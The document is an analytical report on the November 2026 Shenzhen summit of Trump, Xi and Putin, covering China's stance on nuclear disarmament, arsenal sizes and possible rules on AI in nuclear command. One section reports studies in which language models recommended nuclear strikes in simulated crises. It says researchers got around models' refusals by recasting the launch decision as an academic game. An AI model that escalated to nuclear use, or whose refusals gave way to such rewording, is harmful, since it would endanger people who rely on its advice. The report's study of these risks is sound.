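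Most coverage of the November call quotes a Chinese refusal from 16 October 2026. The day before, Trump had said that the United States was in talks with Russia and China to denuclearize the countries with the biggest stockpiles, according to CNA's *Trump says he is talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation* (2026). When a reporter from the German news agency DPA asked for a response, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were on an entirely different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and that the United States should meet its own special responsibility to disarm. She did not say whether the talks Trump described were taking place.

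The refusal is slightly firmer in Chinese than in English. The English version that Brunnstrom and Bu quote uses the phrase "neither fair, reasonable nor realistic". In Ifeng's *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the briefing, the last word is *bu keneng*, "impossible". Both versions include "at this stage", so Beijing was not ruling out such talks forever.

Mao was repeating an established position. Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the idea "unreasonable and unrealistic" in August 2025, according to The Standard's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US Russia unreasonable*. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, used almost the same words as Mao at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva (*Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*). Mao's October answer is therefore good evidence of Chinese policy but weak evidence of what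 Beijing thought about the planned meeting in Shenzhen.

### Beijing's case

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. These figures appear in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026), an Azerbaijani report on Mao's statement. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* gives similar figures and notes that the gap gives China less reason to accept limits.

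Chinese officials also argue that their weapons serve a different purpose. Since its first nuclear test, in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States and Russia both keep that option. A country that intends only to retaliate doesn't need as many warheads as its rivals, as long as enough would survive an attack to do damage that no attacker would accept.

This policy also gives China a reason for secrecy. A small force survives partly because an attacker can't be sure where all of it is, and inspections and data exchanges would reduce that uncertainty. The United States can safely disclose much more because it has submarines at sea and thousands of warheads.

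From Washington's point of view, the pledge is weak because nobody can verify it. It also sets no limit on how many weapons China builds. Shen told the conference that China keeps its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security". But the arsenal has nearly doubled in six years, from SIPRI's estimate of 320 warheads in January 2020, and Beijing has not explained how it calculates the minimum.

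American missile defense is one possible explanation. In 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a project to defend the United States against missile attack, and Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that it could fuel a new arms race. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 Chinese warheads survived a first strike, China fired them all back, and American defenses stopped half, so that 50 got through. If better defenses stopped 90 percent, only 10 would get through, and China would need 500 surviving warheads to get back to 50. A government could therefore expand its arsenal a great deal without giving up a policy of retaliation, and Beijing would be wary of a treaty that limited warheads but not defenses.

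China's remaining argument is about who should disarm first. Mao said there is an international consensus that the United States has a special and primary responsibility to disarm. A 1978 agreement at a special session of the UN General Assembly partly supports this, saying that the states with the largest arsenals bear a special responsibility for nuclear disarmament. But the same sentence gives that responsibility to all nuclear-weapon states, so it supports asking more of Washington and Moscow without exempting Beijing.

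China has also become more selective about which countries it asks to cut their arsenals. In February 2025 Guo called on both Russia and the United States to make "drastic and substantive cuts", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Is Open to Nuclear Talks*. On the day of Mao's statement in October 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make such cuts, as Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports. He clearly meant the United States, since he went on to criticize its ambition to have the world's most robust and modern deterrent. But by SIPRI's count, Russia has the largest arsenal, so Beijing was probably avoiding criticism of a partner.

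In 1982 China said it would take part in nuclear reductions once the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. Washington and Moscow had more than 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s and have about 10,500 now, a fall of more than four-fifths. Beijing has meanwhile replaced its numerical condition with phrases such as "drastic and substantive", which it can always say the others have not yet satisfied. It can fairly point out that each of the other two arsenals is still more than eight times the size of its own, but without a number, Washington and Moscow cannot tell how far they would have to cut before China joined.

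### What different limits would do

Whether three-way limits would be unfair to China depends on their design. The table applies several rules to SIPRI's estimates for January 2026.

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | US warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present totals | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 | 8.1 |
| Cut of 30 percent by all three | 3,529 | 3,794 | 434 | 8.1 |
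| Equal total at China's present level | 620 | 620 | 620 | 1 |
| No limits, China grows to 1,000 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 1,000 | 5.0 |

A freeze would lock in China's present disadvantage of about eight to one. A 30 percent cut by all three countries would keep the same ratio, even though the United States would give up some 1,500 warheads and China 186. With AP's rounded figures, the United States and Russia would each have about 3,500 warheads left and China 420. The cut would also leave China with a smaller force to survive a first strike. Beijing's objection is strongest here, because either rule would make China's inferiority a legal obligation. Japan accepted a similar arrangement for battleships in 1922, with three tons for every five that Britain and the United States could each keep, and resented it enough to leave the system in the 1930s.

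Limiting all three countries to China's number of warheads would fully meet Beijing's objection, but the United States would have to give up 88 percent of its warheads and Russia 89 percent, which neither will do.

New START also set an equal ceiling, but its limit of 1,550 applied only to *deployed strategic* warheads, a much smaller category than the totals above. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use. A country's total inventory also includes warheads stored in reserve and retired ones waiting for dismantlement. "Strategic" weapons are, roughly, the long-range ones that can reach the other side's homeland. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

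SIPRI's more detailed estimates for January 2025 show how much this matters:

| January 2025 | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,477 | 5,177 |
| Russia | 1,718 | 2,591 | 1,150 | 5,459 |
| China | 24 | 576 | 0 | 600 |

Without the retired warheads, the American advantage over China shrinks from more than eight to one to about six to one. If only deployed warheads count, it grows to more than seventy to one, because China has traditionally stored its warheads away from its missiles. The figure of 24 deployed Chinese warheads may be too low, since the Pentagon judged in its December 2025 annual report on China's military that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos.

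A three-way ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would therefore place no practical limit on China for years. It could deploy every warhead it owns and still add 930. The complaint about unequal arsenals is a weak objection to such a treaty, which would in effect allow China to catch up. Beijing's reluctance to discuss even this suggests that it has other concerns, perhaps about having to declare its forces and admit inspectors. But Washington has not publicly offered China an equal ceiling, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

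Washington would also have reason to dislike that ceiling, because most Chinese warheads are in storage and would not be counted. To limit China's arsenal effectively, a treaty would have to cover stored warheads, which no treaty has ever done. Verifying it would require letting foreign inspectors into storage sites, which all three militaries would find hard to accept.

### Washington's case

The American argument is based on the growth of China's arsenal rather than its present size. Chatham House notes that China is reportedly expanding and modernizing its nuclear forces on a larger scale than any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon said it expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. On this view, it makes sense to negotiate before the build-up is complete, because countries rarely agree to scrap newly built missiles.

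In the latest estimates, the growth looks less steady than this argument implies. SIPRI's estimate of China's warheads rose from 410 in January 2023 to 500 in 2024 and 600 in 2025, but only to 620 in January 2026. If China kept adding 20 a year, it would have about 700 in January 2030. The projection of 1,000 by then depends on growth picking up again, to 95 a year. One slow year doesn't show that the expansion is ending, and these outside estimates can change when analysts find new evidence.

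Outsiders have to estimate the size of China's nuclear arsenal because China has never published it. The United States has published its own total in some years, most recently 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, excluding retired ones. American officials say China's secrecy forces them to plan for the worst. China answers that it is open about what matters most, which is when it would use nuclear weapons. Shen called for reducing the role of nuclear weapons in security policy and said that disarmament "is not a mere game of numbers". That seems inconsistent with China's main objection to talks, which is the numerical gap between the arsenals. The case for concealing the size of a small arsenal also weakens as the arsenal grows.

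In February 2026 two senior State Department officials also accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and trying to hide it by "decoupling", Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Decoupling means setting off an explosion inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock waves that monitoring stations pick up. The international organization that runs the stations said that one of them had recorded two very small seismic events that day, but that it could not determine their cause from those data alone. The episode shows why American officials want inspections, though it doesn't prove that China cheated. The accusation was also awkward for Washington, since Trump had threatened in October 2025 to resume American testing. A year later Li told the UN that states must honor their commitments not to test.

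Washington's broadest argument is that it now has to deter two large nuclear rivals at once. It negotiated New START's ceiling in 2010 with only Russia in mind. American planners aim many of their weapons at their rivals' nuclear forces, so each new Chinese silo is a new target. China has built about 320 silos for long-range missiles in its northern and western deserts. If the United States assigned two warheads to each, it would use 640 of the 1,550 that New START allowed, leaving 910 for Russia and all other targets. A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded in 2023 that the United States had to be able to deter both countries at the same time and that its planned forces were not enough to do so.

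This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that deterrence needs only the ability to retaliate, since a few hundred surviving warheads could destroy either country, or both, however many silos China has dug. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Trump's proposal for three-way limits. Under an equal ceiling of 1,550 warheads each, the United States would face a combined 3,100 Russian and Chinese warheads. If Washington believes that it must match the two together, it can't accept equality with each of them, and Beijing and Moscow are unlikely to sign a treaty that allows the United States twice as many warheads as either. American officials have not explained which kind of limit they want, so China is refusing a proposal without clear terms.

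When Mao rejected an earlier call by Rubio for China to join a nuclear deal, she also accused the United States of using a "China threat" as a pretext to expand its military presence in the Asia-Pacific, according to Yeni Şafak's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks*. That could be partly true, but the new silos exist regardless.

### The Vienna talks and the end of New START

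Trump first tried to bring China into nuclear arms talks during his first term. New START was due to expire in February 2021, and his administration said any successor had to include Beijing. China declined an invitation to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna on 22 June 2020. The US envoy, Marshall Billingslea, had Chinese flags placed in front of empty chairs at the meeting and posted a photograph of them, which Chinese officials mocked.

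Two weeks later Fu Cong, who then headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States came down to China's level. He plainly didn't expect Washington to accept. But this is the clearest condition a Chinese official has given in recent years, and at today's numbers meeting it would require the 88 percent cut shown in the table.

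By autumn 2020 Washington had stopped insisting that China join at once and was asking Russia for a temporary freeze on all warheads, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify it. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and quickly agreed with Putin to extend New START for five years, without China. Inspections had stopped early in the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits.

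In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits after the treaty ended. China urged the United States and Russia to resume implementing it, according to CGTN's *China calls on U.S., Russia to uphold nuclear disarmament responsibilities* (2025). This fitted Beijing's view that the largest nuclear powers should act first. It also suited China because the treaty limited the two countries with larger arsenals but not China. New START expired in February 2026, and AP reports that Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China.

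After New START expired, Washington and Beijing each saw their own argument as stronger. The United States and Russia can now load stored warheads onto missiles that carry fewer than they could hold. That would widen the gap in deployed warheads that China complains about, and China won't join talks until Washington has cut its arsenal. American officials can reply that limits on two countries no longer make sense when a third is building quickly, and Washington doesn't want to accept limits that leave China out.

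Beijing has nonetheless been willing to meet American officials about nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian repeated that China would not join disarmament negotiations. Later that month a US delegation seeking a three-way treaty held back-to-back talks with Russia and China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Delegation Holds Back-to-Back Talks with Russia and China*. The US and China had also held a round of arms control consultations in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing evidently also treats nuclear talks as something it can withhold over unrelated disputes, which its official explanation leaves out.

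### Moscow's position

Russia doesn't oppose Chinese participation in principle, but it has not pressed for it. In 2020 its negotiators said that the decision was Beijing's and that they would not push. They also demanded that Britain and France take part if the talks grew beyond two countries. According to the Arms Control Association, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained in February 2025 that "we are going round in circles," with Washington wanting a three-way format and Moscow a five-way one.

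Russia's demand that Britain and France be included has some merit. SIPRI put the British arsenal at 225 warheads in January 2025 and the French at 290, for a total of 515, not far below China's 620. Both countries are American allies bound to help defend NATO members against Russia, so Moscow can reasonably worry about their warheads if Washington thinks China's are enough to upset the balance. The main difference is that China's arsenal has grown much faster than either of theirs. Britain and France have traditionally argued, much as China does, that their forces are already small and that the countries with thousands of warheads should cut first.

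The Kremlin's tone was more accommodating in November 2026. Peskov offered to discuss disarmament and named China as the obstacle, and he did not mention Britain or France in the remarks Kommersant relayed. Moscow may have softened its demand for five-way talks, but it is at least as likely that Peskov saw no need to repeat the demand. Because China was blocking the subject, Russia could offer to discuss disarmament without saying what it would give up or which other countries it wanted to include.

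## What would a three-way rule on AI in nuclear command have to say?

At a minimum, a three-way rule would require that a person decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China accepted that in 2024. It commits neither country to much, since presumably no leader wants to hand that choice to software. AI is more likely to influence a nuclear decision earlier, while officers are working out whether an attack is under way and how their leader could respond. A rule covering this work would matter more, but would be much harder for the three governments to agree on and to check.

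### From the sensors to the launch

The United States, Russia and China organize nuclear command differently and keep most of the details secret, but in each country the process has roughly six steps: detection, assessment, options, decision, transmission and launch.

Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars on the ground track the warheads once they rise above the horizon. AI could pick out faint or unfamiliar signals from large amounts of this data. But a machine-learning system learns from examples, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to train it on tests and simulations. Its performance would therefore be least certain in a real attack. Older software also failed in conditions its designers hadn't foreseen. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for five American missiles.

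Officers then assess whether the signals amount to an attack. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. AI could compare these sources, and intelligence reports, much faster than people can. But if it merged them into a single score, officers might not notice when the satellites and radars disagreed. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, reported a warning of five missiles as a false alarm partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more. A programmer could have built that reasoning into the software only by thinking of it beforehand.

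If the warning looks real, staff present the leader with options, mostly from plans they prepared in peacetime. A language model could summarize those plans, draft new ones or predict how the enemy would respond. A leader with only a few minutes will probably choose from the options listed, so a system could influence the leader's decision by leaving out the option to wait or by presenting a guess about the enemy as a firm forecast.

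An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and might have less than ten minutes to decide, because a land-based missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes and the earlier steps use up part of that time. Russia's published nuclear doctrine also gives the decision to the president. In China it rests with the top Party leadership, and Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. AI could in principle make this decision in the leader's place, and even the narrowest rule would forbid that.

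Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in case an attack killed its leaders, is a harder case. Russia reportedly still has it. By most accounts, once someone activated it in a crisis, it would let a small crew in a bunker launch the remaining missiles if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. People would still launch the missiles, but the leader would have given permission in advance, without knowing the circumstances. A rule on human control would have to specify whether that counts.

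The order then travels to the forces with codes that prove it is genuine. AI could route messages around damaged links and detect intruders, but a faulty or hacked system could block a genuine order, including an order to stop, or help someone forge one. Finally, crews check the order and launch, after which a ballistic missile cannot be recalled. More automation would make this step faster, but it would also remove people who might notice a mistake or refuse to launch.

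General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI could speed up analysis for decision-makers but that a human had to stay in the loop. A rule requiring only that a person give the order would be fully compatible with that plan, since it would allow AI in the satellites, the assessment and the briefing. Stricter rules could require people to check warnings independently, or keep some kinds of AI out of warning and advice.

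### Why a person might defer to a false alarm

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the odds of a real attack on a given day are 1 in 100,000. A warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. (Governments keep the real error rates secret, and nobody knows the true odds of an attack.)

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, we would expect one real attack, which the system would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. So only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The exact calculation divides the chance of a correct alarm by the chance of any alarm:

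(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

That is just under 1 percent. The system seldom makes a mistake, but attacks are so much rarer still that mistakes account for nearly all of its alarms. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| False alarms on 1 day in 10,000 | 9% |
| A crisis raises the odds of attack to 1 in 1,000 that day | 50% |
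| A second, independent system of the same quality also gives an alarm | 91% |
| A second system gives an alarm but always makes the same mistakes as the first | 1% |

Independent confirmation helps far more than a tenfold cut in false alarms. The strongest reason to worry about AI in warning systems is that it could remove that independence. If engineers trained the satellite and radar software on the same simulated attacks, or used one model to interpret both, the two systems could fail together. Officers would then mistake the 1 percent case for the 91 percent case.

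The crisis row matters too, because the same alarm means something different on a quiet day than in the middle of a war. Interpreting it takes political knowledge that missile sensors don't provide. Leaders are also most likely to believe an alarm during a crisis, so a false one would do the most harm then.

A leader with minutes to decide may defer to an alarm even if it is probably false. One reason is that people often hear that a system catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly conclude that an alarm is 99 percent likely to be real. The two possible mistakes also feel very different, because a leader who waits during a real attack may lose missiles, bombers and perhaps the ability to give orders at all. A leader who overrules the machine also takes personal responsibility for the result, usually without being able to see how the machine reached its conclusion. By the time an alarm reaches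 a president, several officers have already taken it seriously.

Better technology could make this worse. If the system gave a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, it would do so about once every 27 years, and most officers would finish their careers without seeing one. They would have good reason to trust the system, even though 91 percent of its alarms would still be false. Researchers call the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence "automation bias".

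AI could also reduce the danger by filtering out false alarms before they reach anyone or by giving people a few more minutes to think. The case for a rule on warning systems rests on people's need for a second source of evidence and enough time to use it, whether or not AI is worse than the software it replaces.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that tested how nine language models behave when they have to choose between restraint and a nuclear strike. In the scenario, two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called "oranium". In each round, both countries simultaneously choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Levels up to 5 are diplomatic and economic, levels 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, level 9 publicly arms nuclear weapons, and level 10 launches them.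 Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so Beta can't go above 8.

The researchers changed only the language of the prompt, and they set up the game so that earlier moves could not cause any difference in a model's choice at round 10. The rest of the title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", refers to the language in which a model was less inclined to recommend a launch.

That finding would complicate a three-way rule if it carried over to military systems. American, Russian and Chinese officers would presumably use AI advisers in their own languages, and those advisers might give different recommendations in the same crisis even if all three countries had built them the same way. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, but it suggests that testing an adviser only in English isn't enough.

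The researchers also had to present the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a strike. All nine models took part when the decision was presented this way. A commercial model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is therefore a poor safeguard, since a user can get around it by rewording the problem.

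The game differs greatly from real nuclear command. Beta can't retaliate and Alpha wins by launching, so the rules reward the choice that deterrence is supposed to make disastrous. A model may launch simply because that is how to win the game. There are also no ambiguous satellite data to interpret and no officers to object. The experiment shows that a model's advice can depend on details that should be irrelevant, but we can't infer from it how often a military system would recommend a strike.

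Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also places models in simulated nuclear crises and, according to its subtitle, finds that the leading ones show "sophisticated reasoning". Their advice could therefore sway people, because a well-argued recommendation is harder to dismiss than a crude one, whether or not it is right. A 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight simulated countries and found that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

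This work supports a rule that covers advice as well as decisions, though none of it shows that any of the three countries uses a language model to advise on nuclear strikes.

### What governments have already promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published that wording, whereas only the US published the sentence about denuclearization in November 2026. The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't mention early warning, advice to leaders or the systems that transmit the order.

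American policy had gone further. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to the assessment of a warning. The same year, the United States, France and Britain jointly made a similar promise at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But these are statements of policy, and a later president can drop them without asking Congress.

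In the annual defense act that Biden signed in December 2024, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision. The provision is harder to undo than a policy document, but it mostly concerns what happens after the president has decided.

Russia's doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president but doesn't mention AI. A year after Lima, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, which noted the Chinese and American pledge and a broader one by France and Britain. The resolution cited no pledge by Russia, the only other country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as a nuclear-weapon state.

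The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, is the broadest of these texts. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to make clear that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Its concerns included false outputs, automation bias, intrusion and shorter response times.

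The table compares how much of the process each text covers, as far as the wording allows.

| Step | Biden and Xi, 2024 | United States, France and Britain, 2022 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No | Probably | Yes |
| Assessment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Options | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Launch | No | Yes | Probably |

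The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding, even on the countries that vote for them.

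A state could support human control and still vote against the resolution. France and Britain both voted no, even though the Assembly had cited their own pledge with approval. A nuclear-armed state could object to other parts of the text, which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use and asks governments to publish how they control their systems. China's abstention is just as hard to interpret. China had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons a year earlier, but the resolution would have extended the principle to the rest of its command system, which it keeps secret.

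The American explanation that is easiest to find concerns a different resolution, a broader text on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia again voted against it, the United Nations reported. China neither opposed it nor abstained. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that American diplomats said the broader text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. Washington had supported a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden. The Trump administration may have had the same objection to the nuclear text, in which case a short agreement among three presidents would suit it better than a UN process.

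The Assembly also put the nuclear question on its agenda for 2026, but the countries that want a broad rule still have little influence over those that would have to follow it. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their nuclear weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026). An April commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), similarly described the 2025 resolution as limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

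### What a three-way pledge would add

If Trump, Xi and Putin had simply repeated the Lima sentence, the main change would have been Russia's signature. Trump would also have been committed to a promise his predecessor made. Both changes would have had some value. Russia's signature would have mattered because its Perimeter system raises more direct concerns about human control than anything the other two are known to operate. But the pledge would still have covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

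The three countries would need more specific wording to deal with the dangers in the earlier steps. They could agree that an alarm produced by AI would reach a leader as a confirmed attack only after people had checked it against a source that did not depend on the same software. In the illustrative example, that check makes the difference between 1 percent and 91 percent. They could require advisers to show the leader the evidence behind an AI recommendation and always include waiting among the options. They could also agree that AI may transmit an order but never create or change one. They would have to decide whether a leader may give permission in advance, as Perimeter seems to allow.

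Another clause could commit each country to tell the others about a serious malfunction, so that they don't mistake sudden activity at its missile bases for preparation for an attack. The clause could also include the reported idea of banning AI cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, since an attack on a rival's warning network could cause a false alarm.

AI was an easier subject than the size of the arsenals because it avoided warhead counts and because Beijing and Washington had already agreed on a sentence about it. It would also be easy for each leader to promise not to give machines authority over his nuclear weapons, since he would keep that authority himself.

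The stricter clauses would affect the three countries unequally. The United States and Russia have had early-warning satellites and radars for decades, while China's network is newer. The Pentagon believes that China is developing the ability to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. A requirement for independent confirmation would probably constrain China most while it was still developing that ability. Beijing might refuse the requirement for that reason, or it might welcome a rule that also slowed the other two.

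### Can anyone check it?

Under New START, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. No comparable inspection exists for software. A country could show inspectors one version of a program and run another, or change the program after they left. No government would let a rival study its warning system closely, because the rival would learn how to deceive it. Even full access to the code would not show whether an officer had weighed the evidence or simply approved what was on the screen.

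Governments could still disclose how many people must confirm a warning, how they train officers to question an automated alarm, or, in general terms, what they do not allow AI to do. The UN resolution encouraged voluntary disclosures of this kind. They could correct false beliefs about what other countries are building, though they would not reveal cheating. Such beliefs are one reason for a country to automate faster.

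The lack of verification matters less for a narrow pledge that humans will make the launch decision than for a stricter rule that also limits AI in warning and advice. A leader gains almost nothing by secretly letting a machine decide, so has little reason to cheat. But faster warning and advice could be a real advantage in a crisis, so the three countries would have the most reason to cheat on those limits, which would also do the most good.

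A narrow pledge could also change nothing, like the promises the three countries made in the 1990s to stop aiming missiles at each other. The United States and Russia agreed to this in 1994, as did Russia and China, and the United States and China followed in 1998. Nobody could verify the promises, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The promises improved the political mood for a while, but they did not reduce the number of weapons or give leaders more time to decide whether to launch. A pledge to keep the launch decision under human control could easily have as little effect, since all three governments say, or at least assume, that a person already makes that decision.

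The pledge could also distract from how little time leaders have to decide. A president who doesn't have to decide before the missiles land has much less need of AI and much less reason to trust an alarm. Countries with submarines at sea could give themselves that time by planning to wait, because an attacker can't expect to destroy the submarines. This change would achieve more than any rule about software, but none of the three governments was reported to be offering it.

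Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at the Moscow international relations institute IMEMO, thought the subject was unsuitable for a meeting of the three leaders. In comments published by Lenta.ru on 16 November, he said AI in weapons of mass destruction was getting too much attention and that working-level discussions at the United Nations were enough for now. "Nobody is ready for serious transparency in this area," he said. He warned that well-meaning slogans would raise more questions than they answered while the technology was changing so fast.

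He also doubted the South China Morning Post's report that AI was under discussion, because China had never shown interest in nuclear transparency. He added, though, that Beijing was even less interested in limits on its arsenal. His reason for doubt is weaker if, by transparency, Beijing meant openness about when it would use its weapons rather than how many it has.

Stefanovich's point about transparency is hard to answer and counts heavily against the stricter clauses. His preference for the United Nations is less convincing. UN members held their first exchange on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, as Klare describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), but the United States and Russia had opposed the resolution behind it. In November the two countries also helped to weaken the outcome of separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether any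 future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Working-level talks can define terms and compare procedures, which three presidents cannot do in one afternoon. But such talks are unlikely to make much progress on nuclear command unless Washington and Moscow tell their diplomats to stop voting no, an instruction the presidents could give.

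## How did Beijing answer, and what did the three leaders sign?

Beijing agreed to host the three-way meeting but never agreed to negotiate limits on its weapons. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin released a short declaration with four points, only one about nuclear weapons. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. They announced no arms reduction talks, set no timetable and did not mention artificial intelligence. Trump and Xi discussed AI in their own talks, but only one American official has described a specific agreement on it.

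### From "in communication" to a date

In October the Foreign Ministry rejected three-way disarmament negotiations. In November reporters asked instead about a leaders' meeting. Li and Li counted five such exchanges through the day after Rubio's call with Wang, and each time the ministry's spokespeople replied that China was "in communication with relevant parties" about "a meeting between the three heads of state". If the call changed Beijing's position, its spokespeople did not show it at once.

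This reply hinted that Beijing might not oppose the meeting. The ministry's spokespeople could have called it hypothetical or repeated the October refusal, but they did neither. However, they avoided saying whether the idea had come from Washington or Moscow.

The White House confirmed the meeting on 13 November, and the Kremlin had done so by the 15th, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *White House and Kremlin confirm Nov. 19 summit* (2026). China, the host, confirmed last, on Monday 16 November, when a Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that Xi "will hold a China-Russia-U.S. summit" with Putin and Trump in Shenzhen on the 19th. The one-sentence announcement, in People's Daily's *Xi to hold China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), used "summit" instead of "meeting" and named Xi as the one holding it, but still gave no agenda.

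The delay is weak evidence of reluctance. Beijing often announces Xi's meetings late, and in October 2025 it confirmed his meeting with Trump in Busan only one day ahead. Its announcements also seldom include an agenda. But the timing suited China. By the time Beijing spoke, Trump had been publicly committed for three days and could hardly have pulled out over a thin nuclear agenda. And since China had never publicly said it would discuss its arsenal, nobody could accuse it of backing out.

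### At Kylin Villa

The three leaders met on the afternoon of Thursday 19 November at Kylin Villa in Shenzhen. Trump had already met Xi alone that day, for their third substantial meeting of the year. He added a separate session with Putin, their first talks since a 2025 meeting in Alaska that produced no deal on Ukraine. AP reports that Chinese officials kept a Bloomberg reporter out of the three-way meeting because she had asked a question at the earlier session between Trump and Xi.

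Trump opened by saying that the three countries were in a unique position to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk that someone would use them. He added, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up." Putin said the three countries shared responsibility for peace as victors in the Second World War, and he brought up Ukraine.

In remarks that Chinese state media published before the session, Xi was more careful and did not mention the number of weapons. He said that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He called for every effort to prevent it, for adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and for global strategic stability, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

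Trump had therefore named two nuclear aims, fewer weapons and less risk, while Xi had named only less risk. The declaration is much closer to Xi's remarks. It includes the sentence about nuclear war, strategic stability, risk and non-proliferation, but nothing about reducing the number of weapons. This doesn't prove that Chinese officials drafted it, because diplomats had probably settled the text beforehand and Xi may have been reading out lines that all three governments had approved. Either way, he didn't have to accept any nuclear wording that he hadn't already used.

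Only Trump's opening remarks fit the description "calls for fewer nuclear weapons", which The Straits Times used in its headline to describe how the summit ended.

### The declaration

The "Heads of State Declaration toward Peace" is a political statement, not a treaty, and is a little over 200 words long in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The leaders may not have signed it, since Reuters and The Straits Times say governments released or issued the text and don't mention signatures. Putin told reporters afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

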